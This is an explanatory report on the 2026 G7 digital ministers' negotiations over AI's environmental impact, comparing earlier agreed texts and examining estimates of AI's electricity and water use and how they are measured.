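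The outcome partly matches France's fallback, which was a document in the presidency's name alone. The ministers adopted three paragraphs on resources in the declaration and nothing else on the subject. The supporting papers are France's own or come from other institutions, so the resources annex is more or less the fallback. AFP's report that the talks produced all four planned annexes makes them sound equal, but the ministers did not adopt this one.

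France's two overviews only list what governments, companies and researchers already do. They contain the words that the declaration lacks, but mostly in descriptions of other people's work. France did not need American consent for them, so it could have published a political statement that digital technology damages the environment and that governments should measure the damage in a common way. In return for this restraint, France got a joint text that mentions and links to the overviews, so officials in later talks can cite them as something all seven governments have noted.

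The principles on minors had stronger backing. Within three weeks, the G7 leaders at Evian welcomed them as principles "adopted by our ministers" and asked the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress. The ministers had adopted no paper on resources for the leaders to welcome.

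## Had the United States already agreed to any of this?

Yes, it had agreed to much of it. The Trump administration refused to join a statement on "sustainable" AI in Paris in February 2025, but over the next year or so it accepted three international texts about the energy and resources that AI needs. Several phrases in the May 2026 declaration come almost word for word from two of those texts.

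### The Paris summit statement, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series that Britain started in 2023. One of the six priorities in the summit's statement is "making AI sustainable for people and the planet". The passage on energy mostly reports what happened at the event. Participants had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", promoted an international discussion on AI and the environment, and welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy.

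The statement contains no targets or requests for measurement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, found no substantial commitments on AI's environmental impact in the statement. Signing would therefore have required very little of the United States. If the environmental language was a reason for the refusal, the administration probably objected to the idea or the precedent.

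Sources differ slightly on how many signed. Canada, which chaired the G7 that year, published a copy that lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, and the website Climate Action gives 63 signatories, 61 of them countries. Late signatures and different ways of counting the two unions would explain the differences. AFP's figure of 160 is most likely a slip for 60. All G7 members except the United States and the United Kingdom signed.

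A British government spokesperson explained the refusal by saying the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The environment was therefore not among Britain's official reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted those reasons, telling the BBC it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal and questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for power.

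The United States declined to explain why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS wrote that the Americans "reportedly" disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. Because this account is second-hand and the environment is only one of the four complaints, it doesn't show whether the United States would have signed a version without the environmental priority. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance mainly argued that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

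### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France used the same summit to launch the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners at the launch, including 37 technology companies. It names ten supporting governments, three of them in the G7: France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* names the same three and adds that the European Commission had expressed support. Neither list includes Canada, Italy, Japan or the United States.

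The coalition is not binding, but its members endorse a "shared vision" far more demanding than the summit statement. It warns that AI's footprint could "undermine our global climate goals" if left unchecked. It calls for standard ways to measure AI's environmental impacts, mechanisms for companies to report them, and a "multi-criteria" analysis of AI systems over their whole life, which for hardware runs from mining through energy and water use to electronic waste.

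Most of this reappeared in what France wanted from the G7 in 2026, including the term "multi-criteria". So France was trying to bring into the G7 a programme that only two other members had endorsed. Canada, Italy and Japan had not joined the coalition, which is a reason to doubt that the 2026 dispute was simply six governments against one. They may well have had no objection to the programme, though, since all three had signed the summit statement.

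Britain rejected the statement, which says little about the environment, but supported the coalition, whose text covers it at length. This is consistent with the official explanation that Britain rejected the statement for reasons other than the environment.

Several American companies also went further than their government. AMD, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce were founding members, so they had nominally endorsed public reporting of AI's environmental impact fifteen months before French officials said Washington would not discuss regulating "industry players". Endorsing a voluntary vision is easy, and a company can support disclosure in general while opposing any rule that requires it.

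France could also pursue common measurement outside the G7. The Coalition for Sustainable AI lists a joint effort to coordinate technical standards for AI's environmental impact, which France leads with the International Telecommunication Union and two large standards organisations, ISO and IEEE. The group published its first version at the Paris summit and an update for the India summit a year later. Standards bodies can define how to measure water use and carbon emissions, but France would need governments to make companies use the method.

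### Kananaskis, June 2025

Four months after the Paris summit, G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada and adopted a statement called AI for Prosperity. The United States accepted it, as heise online's *Summit declaration* reported at the time.

The G7 leaders wrote that they "will power AI now and into the future". They recognised that wider use of AI would put growing pressure on electricity grids, "produce negative externalities" and affect the security, resilience and affordability of energy. They promised to support innovation that makes AI models more energy- and resource-efficient, and to "strive to identify solutions" that reduce negative externalities, benefit people and preserve natural resources. They also told their ministers to write a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year.

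The United States accepted a statement that AI will produce negative externalities eleven months before it accepted the weaker sentence in the Paris declaration. Pollution is the textbook example of a negative externality, so the earlier statement came close to saying that AI will damage the environment.

The leaders mention neither the environment nor the climate in the statement. The closest they come is promising to cooperate on energy solutions "that support our respective national and international commitments". Heise online took this to include climate targets, which is reasonable for the European members. But "respective" refers to each country's own commitments, so a government without climate targets promises nothing about the climate.

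### The Toronto Work Plan, October 2025

The eight-point G7 Energy and AI Work Plan was the most detailed text on AI's energy use that the United States had accepted before the Paris meeting. The energy ministers delivered it in Toronto on 30 October 2025, and Canada published it the next day. Australia, South Korea and Ukraine also endorsed it.

Most of the plan is about supplying electricity to AI data centres. In the first commitment, the ministers promise to work towards "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable" energy for them, using a wide range of technologies and choosing sites that suit the local energy system. They also want to use AI to speed up the regulatory review of energy projects, and to protect data centres and their equipment from infiltration.

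But the ministers also discuss demand, including how data centres could vary their electricity use to help the grid. For example, a company training a model might pause for two hours on a winter evening, when households need power most, and make up the time overnight. They add that smaller or compressed models fitted to a particular task can save resources and money. A company that sorts customer emails may not need a model that can also write software.

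The fifth commitment is the one that matters for the Paris dispute. The ministers promise to promote better understanding and more transparency about the "energy and resource requirements" of AI models and data centres. One way is to identify voluntary initiatives from industry, universities or mixed groups that improve "measurement, monitoring and reporting" of what AI models and hardware need, "including their externalities".

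This is quite close to what France asked for seven months later. Reporting goes further than measuring, because a company can measure its electricity use without disclosing it, while a report lets others compare and check the figure. "Resource requirements" can include water and metals, and "externalities" can include emissions and pollution. France therefore had some basis, in a text Washington had accepted, for the many references to carbon and water in its overview of measurement initiatives.

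The ministers promise only to find existing initiatives and develop voluntary ones. They do not promise to make companies take part, to agree on one method or to publish any figures themselves. France's proposal for common standards went further, as did its wish for more open data if that meant asking companies for figures they would not volunteer.

In the seventh commitment, the ministers say they will share examples of "circularity" in data centres, meaning the repair, reuse and recycling of equipment. The aim is again to reduce negative externalities and preserve natural resources. Electronic waste was on France's list in 2026, so here too the United States had already accepted a version of the idea, limited to sharing examples.

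The ministers use the word "environment" only in the name of their meeting and in the phrase "enabling environment". They do not mention water, carbon, emissions or the climate, but they promise to identify solutions with the IEA's Energy and AI Observatory "where appropriate". The United States evidently had no objection to using the observatory, even though it had refused to sign the Paris summit statement that welcomed it.

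### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States also endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), dated 19 February, before the G7 talks began. The declaration's endorsers are 90 countries, including all seven G7 members, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. China, Russia and Iran also endorsed it, which shows that it required little of its endorsers.

In a section headed "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency", the participants recognise "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stress the importance of energy-efficient AI. They also recognise that a set of voluntary principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI "would guide us". They only "take note" of most of the summit's other products, such as a charter on access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. The participants thus received the energy principles somewhat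 more warmly than most of the other products, and much more warmly than the G7 ministers received the French papers in May.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI describes the ten principles as a roadmap for AI that minimises the use of resources and makes the technology more accessible. It says that 22 nations back them but does not name those nations, so the United States may or may not be one of them. The safest claim is that the United States endorsed a declaration that describes the principles favourably.

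*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, interprets the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance of AI. The texts on energy fit this interpretation, since both the Toronto plan and the New Delhi declaration rely on voluntary measures and leave governments free to decide what to do at home.

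G7 digital officials held their first working session five days after the New Delhi declaration. The title they eventually chose for Priority 3, "resilience and resource efficiency", is close to the heading in that declaration. Nobody has said publicly that the negotiators borrowed it, but all seven governments had just accepted very similar wording, which would have made it an obvious alternative once "environmental impact" had failed.

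### Toronto and Paris side by side

The digital ministers wrote in Paris that they were "building on" the Toronto plan. The two texts compare as follows:

| Subject | Toronto, October 2025 | Paris, May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | "Secure, reliable, durable, and affordable", for AI data centres | The same four adjectives, for digital technology and the wider economy | Repeated |
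| Measuring what AI uses | A commitment to identify voluntary initiatives on "measurement, monitoring and reporting" | Ministers note France's work on an overview of such initiatives and call voluntary sharing of knowledge important | Repeated, but weaker |
| Externalities | Part of what measurement of AI models and hardware should cover | A result of shortcomings in energy generation and resource use | Repeated, with a different cause |
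| Natural resources | To be preserved, partly by sharing examples of reuse and recycling | To be preserved, by unspecified "solutions" | Aim repeated, method dropped |
| Data centres | Named in six of the eight points | Not named | Dropped |
| Flexible electricity use | Data centres could adjust their demand to help the grid | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| "Domestic priorities" and "international commitments" | Attached to several promises | Not mentioned | Dropped |
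| Growing consumption | Energy demand from AI and data centres | Energy and natural resources used by all digital technology | Widened |
| Pressure on grids | No such warning | A warning that applies "at current energy production levels" | Added |

As the first row shows, the energy ministers had already used the ambiguous word "durable" under a Canadian chair, so the French officials who drafted the 2026 text were probably reusing agreed language, not introducing the word deliberately or by mistake. Someone in Toronto may have valued the double meaning, since Canada's government works in both English and French, but there is no evidence of that. The stray bracket after "affordable" is also less likely to mark a dispute over the four adjectives, because all seven governments had accepted the same list seven months earlier.

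The G7 digital ministers took the warning about grids from the Kananaskis statement but left out its claim that AI would produce negative externalities. They also took the commitment to powering AI and the promise to "strive" for solutions from Kananaskis, and added a promise to help those solutions spread.

The effect of dropping "domestic priorities" and "international commitments" is harder to judge. The first phrase lets a government burn as much gas as it likes, and the second lets a European minister cite the Paris climate agreement. Without them, the declaration has one fewer loophole but no link to any climate treaty.

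The Paris declaration is weaker on measurement than the Toronto text. In Toronto the ministers committed to promoting transparency, while in Paris they acknowledged that sharing knowledge is important. The Paris section on resources uses the word "reporting" only in its description of France's overview. The omission of the term "data centres" is odder still, since the American government had accepted it repeatedly in October.

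### What was new in May 2026

The main novelty was that the G7's digital ministers were now addressing AI's energy use. Until then, leaders and energy ministers had done the G7's recent work on the subject. The declaration that the digital ministers adopted at their previous meeting, in Montréal in December 2025, did not mention how much energy AI uses (G7, 2025). The ministers wrote only that AI should mitigate "negative externalities".

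The ministers' different roles may help explain why the United States resisted in Paris what it had accepted in Toronto. Energy ministers mostly ask how to supply a data centre with power. Digital ministers deal with the companies that run it, so a sentence about measurement that looks harmless in an energy plan could lead to a reporting rule if they adopted it. No American official has given this as the reason, but it fits the French account that Washington refused to discuss regulating the industry.

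The ministers also widened the subject from AI to the whole digital sector, and recognised that the resources it consumes "often span a highly distributed value and supply chain". That can include the mines and factories behind a phone or a server. This supported the case made by France, which attributes most of the sector's footprint to manufacturing, but the ministers made no commitment on it.

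In New Delhi three months earlier, the United States had already accepted that AI puts demands on energy and natural resources. It had also accepted a similar statement about grids at Kananaskis. The "huge step" that Le Hénanff described, according to Pisonero Hernández, was therefore more an advance in the digital talks than a change in American policy.

The United States did not go back on its word either when it rejected the phrase "environmental impact". None of the three texts it had accepted contains the phrase or describes AI as a problem for the climate. France was asking for a new commitment, and when the Americans refused, the negotiators mostly reused sentences the United States had already signed. A government that wants companies to report how much energy their AI models use would still do better to cite the Toronto plan than the Paris declaration.

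## How much energy and water does AI use, and how well is it measured?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, slightly more than mainland France used, and AI probably accounted for about a third of that. Both numbers are estimates, because most AI companies do not publish how much electricity or water their models use, so researchers infer it from sales of chips and servers. Their projections of electricity use by all data centres in 2030 range from 500 to 1,500 TWh.

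### Electricity

The figure of 485 TWh comes from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in 2026. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The agency found that data centres' consumption grew by 17% in 2025 and expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030.

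The agency projects that these specialised centres will use about 465 TWh in 2030, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a company blog. A third of that is 155 TWh, or 32% of what all data centres used in 2025. By 2030 the specialised centres' share would be 49%. These percentages only roughly measure AI's share, because ordinary data centres run AI models too.

The IEA's 2025 report put the American share of the world's data centre electricity use in 2024 at 45% and Europe's at 15%. The world total was 415 TWh, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, so these shares come to about 185 TWh and 60 TWh. The United States, Europe and China together accounted for about 85% of the total, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. The IEA expected consumption to grow by about 240 TWh by 2030 in the United States, which objected to the French proposal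 and already uses the most, and by about 45 TWh in Europe.

Three French groups have made their own estimates. The lowest comes from the Académie des technologies, a national body of engineers and scientists. Its *Les consommations du numérique en 2030* (2026) projects 500 TWh for all data centres in 2030, with a maximum of 700. The Shift Project (2025), a think tank that works on cutting carbon emissions, projects up to 1,500 TWh if current trends continue. The association Green IT published an estimate for AI alone in September 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA pourrait multiplier par sept ses dégâts sur l'environnement et la santé*, Green IT expects AI's consumption to rise from 174 to 1,169 TWh in five years, more than the IEA expects for all data centres.

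| Estimate | All data centres, latest year | AI, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 485 TWh (2025) | About 155 TWh, in specialised centres | 950 TWh | About 465 TWh, in specialised centres |
| Académie des technologies | 270–320 TWh (2023) | Not given | 500 TWh, at most 700 | Not given |
| The Shift Project | 600 TWh (2024) | 15% of the total | Up to 1,500 TWh | At least 35% of the total |
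| Green IT | Not given | 174 TWh | Not given | 1,169 TWh |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the gap comes from what each group counts. In We Demain's interview *L'insoutenable légèreté de l'IA*, The Shift Project gave a figure of 600 TWh for 2024, 185 TWh more than the IEA's. The Shift Project includes cryptocurrency among the causes of growth, while the Académie counts it separately and the IEA has usually left it out. The Académie estimates that Bitcoin mining alone used about 125 TWh a year in 2023–24, which could explain about two thirds of the 185 TWh difference.

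The groups also disagree about how much electricity data centres used in the past. The Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, estimated that American data centres consumed 170 TWh in 2023. The estimate is widely used, and the IEA adopted it, but the Académie doubts it. The Académie points out that the country had about 17 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2022. If those sites ran at 60% of capacity, they would use 17 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.6, or about 89 TWh a year. This check is useful only if the 17 gigawatts is a full count. The Académie had no firm explanation for the gap but suggested that the higher figure might include bitcoin mining.

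To estimate the electricity that AI uses, researchers usually start from chips. The Académie's calculation for 2023 goes as follows:

- Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. At 61% use, that is about 3.7 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.
- The processors and network cards around the chip add about 80%, which brings the total to 6.7 MWh.
- Cooling and other overhead add another 20%, for about 8 MWh. The Académie rounds this up to 10.
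- Companies bought the equivalent of about a million H100s that year, so generative AI added roughly 10 TWh.

Each step involves a guess, and the guesses are multiplied together. Green IT's two studies show how widely the assumptions can vary. In its first edition, Green IT (2025) assumed that annual sales of AI chips would rise from 9 million to 61 million by 2030. In the second, it assumed that the number of chips in use would rise only from 13 million to 25 million, but that each would draw about three times as much power. Both editions conclude that AI's footprint will grow almost sevenfold, but because they assume such different futures, their agreement gives that figure less support than it seems to.

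The Académie's low projection depends mostly on how much investment it expected in AI data centres. The Académie estimated that $50 billion buys a million H100s, which use 10 TWh a year. At that rate, the IEA's projection would require about $2 trillion of investment. The Académie thought this unlikely, partly because AI companies do not yet earn enough and partly because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the chips, cannot expand quickly.

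The argument about money is weaker than it was. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to invest 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. Even if spending then stopped growing, the total since the start of 2025 would pass $2 trillion in 2028. Not all of it will go to AI, but the sum is no longer far-fetched. The IEA's estimate for 2025 is already close to what the Académie projects for 2030. The Académie's projection can be right only if growth nearly stops or the IEA's current estimate is far too high.

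The Académie has a stronger case when it points to the IEA's forecasting record. In 2024 the agency warned that data centres could use 1,000 TWh by 2026, yet its estimate for 2025 is less than half that. Its current projection of 950 TWh in 2030 is more cautious. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that the IEA has barely changed its 2030 outlook despite the boom, because gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips are all in short supply. The 950 TWh projection seems the best single number to use, although it could easily prove too high if AI investment falls.

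Emissions are even harder to estimate because they also depend on how clean the electricity is. The Académie's central case for 2030 is 500 TWh of electricity at 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or 70 million tonnes. Green IT's figure is 636 million tonnes for AI alone, about nine times as much, because its electricity figure is 2.3 times the Académie's and its emissions per kilowatt-hour are nearly four times as high.

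That second difference is partly about accounting. Green IT assumes that each country's mix of power stations stays the same. The Académie gives large technology companies credit for the clean power they buy, though it has doubts about doing so. A rich company can buy certificates for a region's wind power and report low emissions even if the region's total emissions stay the same, because its neighbours are left with the electricity from coal and gas.

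### Water

A data centre withdraws water when it takes it from a river, an aquifer or the mains, and consumes the part it does not return, most of which evaporates. As the Académie explains, a site that runs river water through its cooling system may withdraw a lot and return all of it, slightly warmer. A site that sprays water into a stream of air loses it as vapour. Google and Meta rely mostly on evaporation and consume about three quarters of what they withdraw.

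Most of the water that data centres consume is used off site. The Académie cites IEA estimates that data centres worldwide consumed 560 million cubic metres in 2023. A quarter went to cooling on site, about two thirds to producing energy, mainly electricity, and the rest to manufacturing chips. The IEA puts data centres' electricity use that year at 350 TWh, which works out to 0.4 litres of water on site and 1.6 litres in total per kilowatt-hour. A company that reports only its cooling water may therefore omit three quarters of the water it depends on.

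Solar panels and wind turbines need a hundredth or less of the water that fossil-fuel power stations use, according to the Académie, so a cleaner grid would cut most of this hidden water consumption.

The same IEA scenario has data centres consuming 1.2 billion cubic metres of water in 2030, including 420 million for cooling. The Académie des technologies' *Consommation du numérique* (2026), a press release issued ahead of the G7 meeting, presents these figures among the key points of the Académie's own report. But in that scenario, data centres use almost twice the 500 TWh of electricity the Académie expects. At the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour, the Académie's forecast would imply about 630 million cubic metres.

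Some published figures are less careful. El Mestiri's column *L’IA : à quand une transparence écologique ?*, citing a UN report, puts data centres' water use at 764 billion litres (0.76 billion cubic metres) in 2025 and 9 billion cubic metres a year by 2030. That is a nearly twelvefold rise in a period when the IEA expects electricity use to double, so the two water figures almost certainly count different things. The column also attributes 1.5% of the world's electricity use to AI, but that is the IEA's figure for all data centres.

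French data centres use little water directly. They used 681,000 cubic metres in 2023, the latest figure from Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA est un défi environnemental pour la planète* (2026). Le Fil IA is a news site written by AI agents without human review, and its piece summarises an article on a French Senate report. Google alone consumed about 20 million cubic metres worldwide in 2022.

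The Académie gives Arcep's figure for 2022 as 482,000 cubic metres, which suggests a rise of 41% in a year. Some or all of that rise may come from a change of definition, because the Académie describes the 2022 volume as water withdrawn, while Le Fil IA describes the following year's as water consumed.

The volume of water used is also not a very good measure of harm. Suppose two data centres each evaporate a million cubic metres a year. One draws on a river that carries 2 billion cubic metres a year, so it removes 0.05% of the flow. The other draws on an aquifer that rain refills at 20 million a year, and farms and towns already take 19 million of that. The second data centre takes all that is left, so the next dry year will cause a shortage. Zimmer (2026) writes in *IA : Les data centers posent-ils un vrai problème de consommation d’eau ?* that data centres use little water nationally compared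 with farming or industry, but can add to the strain in regions already in drought.

Evaporative cooling in data centres needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers tend to be low. The power station that supplies a data centre may be in another river basin, and the factory that makes its chips may be on another continent. Taiwan restricted water supplies to its chip makers during a drought in 2021. A world total adds all this water together regardless of when and where it is used, so a local authority can't learn much from it.

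### France's own figures

The French press kit puts digital technology's share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at about 4%, which is defensible but on the high side. The Shift Project uses the same figure. The Académie estimates digital technology's share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions at 3.3% in 2023 and 3.4% in 2030. For all greenhouse gases, the press kit's measure, the Académie's figure is only about 2.5%.

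The press kit's other two figures, 7% by 2040 and nearly 80% of the footprint from making equipment, are probably for France, not the world, because they closely match two French estimates. In 2020 a French Senate committee projected that digital technology would produce 6.7% of France's own emissions by 2040. In 2022 Arcep and the French environment agency attributed 78% of the carbon footprint of digital technology in France to manufacturing. The Académie expects the worldwide share to stay almost flat until 2030, which neither supports nor rules out 7% by 2040.

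The 80% figure depends heavily on whether it describes France or the world. Suppose making a server emits 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the server uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours over its life. On a grid that emits 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, running it adds 1.6 tonnes, so manufacturing accounts for 65% of the total. On a grid that emits 400 grams, running it adds 16 tonnes, and manufacturing's share falls to 16%. France has very clean electricity and imports most of its devices, so manufacturing has the larger share there.

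Green IT estimates that manufacturing accounts for only 7% of AI's footprint in 2025 and 4% in 2030, even though operators replace AI servers after about three years. It found that 56% of AI data centres are in the United States and 16% in China, where gas and coal supply much of the electricity. The study covers servers and buildings but not phones, computers or networks, according to We Demain's *IA : son empreinte environnementale pourrait être multipliée par sept d’ici 2030* (2026).

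Green IT measured sixteen indicators, using the kind of multi-criteria method that France wanted the G7 to adopt. Greenhouse gases make up a third of the impacts it found. The rest include water pollution that feeds algae, fine particles in the air, and the depletion of minerals and fuels. Generating electricity still causes more than nine tenths of the combined footprint.

This partly supports the American preference for discussing energy, but not the declaration's approach, because the ministers named no source of power. If Green IT is right, low-carbon electricity for data centres was the most useful item on France's original list, but it was no longer among France's aims by May. Longer-lasting equipment would help much more with phones and laptops than with AI.

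### Thirteen ways to measure AI

Researchers have known for years about gaps in the data on AI's environmental impact. The OECD's *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* (2022) identified five, including the lack of common standards and the difficulty of separating AI from other computing in the same building. Latitude Media found that, in company reports for 2023, Google published its data centres' electricity use, Microsoft did not, and Amazon gave only a company-wide figure. The International Telecommunication Union's *Measuring what matters* (2026) still lists reliance on indirect estimates, poor reporting of water and waste, and units that cannot be compared.

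*L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA*, a French Senate report by three senators published on 21 September 2026, similarly found a lack of reliable data on AI's water and electricity use, according to Carbonnet (2026) in *Faire la transition vers une IA durable constitue un impératif environnemental*. The Senate committee adopted the report unanimously after nine months of work, according to KultureGeek's *Le Sénat veut faire de la France une pionnière de l'IA*. The report's 16 recommendations include a common European standard and an "ecoscore" for the main language models. The report also found no consensus that AI's environmental benefits outweigh its footprint.

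The French presidency's overview for the G7 lists 13 existing voluntary initiatives. Six are standards, specifications or technical reports, five are tools, and two are disclosures by companies that develop AI.

| Type | Initiatives | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, specifications and technical reports | ISO/IEC TR 20226; ITU-T L.1801 with ETSI ES 204 135; IEEE P7100; CEN/CLC/TR 18145; AFNOR Spec 2314; Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Mostly the whole life of an AI system; the last one covers energy and carbon |
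| Tools | EcoLogits; AI Energy Score; ML.ENERGY; Green Algorithms; Alumet | Mostly energy, sometimes carbon; only EcoLogits covers water and materials |
| Disclosures | Google; Mistral AI | One company's own service or model |

The standards cover more than the tools do. IEEE P7100 covers energy, water, carbon, materials, waste and computing efficiency. It also includes a method for separating AI from other work on shared machines, which addresses one of the gaps the OECD identified. The standard will produce data only when companies apply it.

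Software that measures a chip's power use works only for someone with access to the machine. A university can download an open model and measure its energy use in a laboratory, but it has to estimate a closed model's. It cannot base that estimate on the quality of the answers, since Arcep (2026) found that the most capable models do not always use the most energy.

The overview's entry for the ISO report lists accuracy, error rates and bias as the resources measured. These describe how well an AI system performs, not what it consumes, so someone probably pasted in text about a different document.

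Even basic measures such as water usage effectiveness (WUE) are defined differently. WUE is usually the litres of water a data centre uses per kilowatt-hour consumed by its computers, but the Académie divides by all the electricity the site uses. If a site uses 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers do (a PUE of 1.3), a standard WUE of 1.5 becomes 1.15 by the Académie's method, although the site uses the same amount of water.

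### What Google and Mistral disclosed

Google and Mistral, a French AI developer, published their figures in the summer of 2025. The overview includes no disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft.

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The median text prompt to its Gemini apps | A 400-token answer from its Large 2 model, about a page of text |
| Energy | 0.24 watt-hours | Not given |
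| Greenhouse gases | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres, used directly | 45 millilitres, in a life-cycle assessment |
| Materials | Not given | 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, a unit for the depletion of minerals and metals |
| Training | Left out | Included in a separate total |

On these numbers, Mistral's answer produces 38 times the emissions of Google's and uses 173 times as much water. The two figures were calculated differently, so they don't show that Mistral's model is that much worse. Google's is for a typical prompt, which may be short and get a short reply, while Mistral's is for an answer of fixed length. Google also accounts for the clean power it buys when it calculates emissions.

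Google's and Mistral's water figures cover different things, but this explains only part of the gap between them. Google leaves out the water that power stations use. At the IEA's world average of about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 0.24 watt-hours of electricity requires another 0.26 millilitres. Adding this doubles Google's figure to 0.52 millilitres, and Mistral's is still almost 90 times as high. The rest of the gap could come from hardware manufacture, the length of the answer, less efficient machines or different assumptions about water, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

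Mistral gives more information than Google about the whole life of its model, and estimated that training and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gases and required 281,000 cubic metres of water. Google gives more detail about a very widely used service, but no total. Neither company has published enough for others to recalculate its result.

### From one request to a year

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per text request can still show how small amounts of electricity add up. At that rate, 10 billion requests a day would use 2.4 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, which is less than 0.2% of what data centres used in 2025. The IEA similarly calculated that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year.

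The simple multiplication leaves out several things:

- **Long requests.** Google's figure is a median, so half of all requests use more. A yearly total requires the average, which a small number of very long requests can raise a great deal.
- **Agents, reasoning and video.** The IEA estimates that such tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If one request in a hundred used a thousand times as much, the yearly total would rise from 0.9 to 9.6 TWh.
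- **Training.** The Académie cites estimates of 50 to 60 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023. That would add 6 or 7% to the original total, and developers train new models all the time.
- **Hardware.** The electricity used to make the chips, servers and buildings is not in the figure, and neither is the electricity that users' own devices and the networks consume.

Even 9.6 TWh is only about 6% of the roughly 155 TWh that specialised AI data centres used in 2025. Most of AI's electricity must therefore go to uses not covered by figures for a typical chatbot request, so a company can truthfully call the electricity for one request trivial while a grid operator worries about the total.

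Figures per request also go out of date quickly. According to KultureGeek, the Senate report repeats the claim that a request to generative AI uses about ten times as much electricity as a Google search. That comparison comes from estimates of roughly 3 watt-hours for a chatbot request and 0.3 for a search. Google's later figure for a text request is below the old figure for a search. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But total consumption keeps rising because more people use AI and give it longer tasks.

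Energy per request is a poor measure for agentic AI, the subject of the Inria paper that the G7 ministers noted. A single request may lead an agent to call a model hundreds of times, search the web and run programs. A more useful figure would be the energy needed to finish a defined job, such as fixing a software bug, including the energy used in failed attempts.

Public procurement, the subject of the unfinished OECD paper, is one way to obtain such figures. ITU wants governments to include sustainability scores in their buying decisions, and the French senators want public purchasing to favour AI that uses fewer resources. A ministry buying an AI assistant could require every bidder to run the same hundred tasks and report the electricity and water used, measured within the same boundaries.

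## Why did the United States object?

The American government doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it rejected the words "environmental impact". The White House news list for Kratsios's office has no entries between 22 May and 21 July 2026, and so nothing on the Paris meeting, although the office did announce the result of a G20 technology meeting that the United States hosted that September. Any account of the reasons therefore has to rely on what the administration wrote and did elsewhere.

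That record supports three possible objections. American officials may have doubted that AI does serious harm to the environment. They may have opposed measures such as limits or reporting duties for data centres. Or they may have objected to addressing the issue through the G7, because they do not want any international commitments on AI.

### "Build, Baby, Build!"

The main source is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. Kratsios, who represented the United States in Paris, signed its introduction with David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI, and Marco Rubio. They promised to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" and summed up their approach as "Build, Baby, Build!"

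The White House argued that AI needs far more electricity than the country can generate, that China has expanded its grid while American capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s", and that environmental permits take too long. The claim about capacity is wrong if taken literally, since US generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980. But electricity demand barely grew for about 15 years from the mid-2000s, so utilities were no longer used to building quickly.

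Most of the proposals on data centres would loosen environmental law:

| Existing rule | What it does | What the White House proposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) | Makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it | New exemptions for data centre work that normally has no significant effect |
| Clean Water Act, section 404 | Requires a permit to fill in wetlands or streams | Consider one nationwide permit for data centres, with no notice before construction |
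| Clean Air Act, Clean Water Act and the law on contaminated sites | Limit pollution and make polluters clean up | "Streamlining or reducing" the regulations under them |
| FAST-41 | Coordinates the permits for large projects on one timetable | Use it for all eligible data centres and their power projects |

Under the nationwide permit, a company could fill in a stream for a large data centre without first telling the federal engineers who issue such permits. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* (2025) described the programme as gradually weakening environmental protections.

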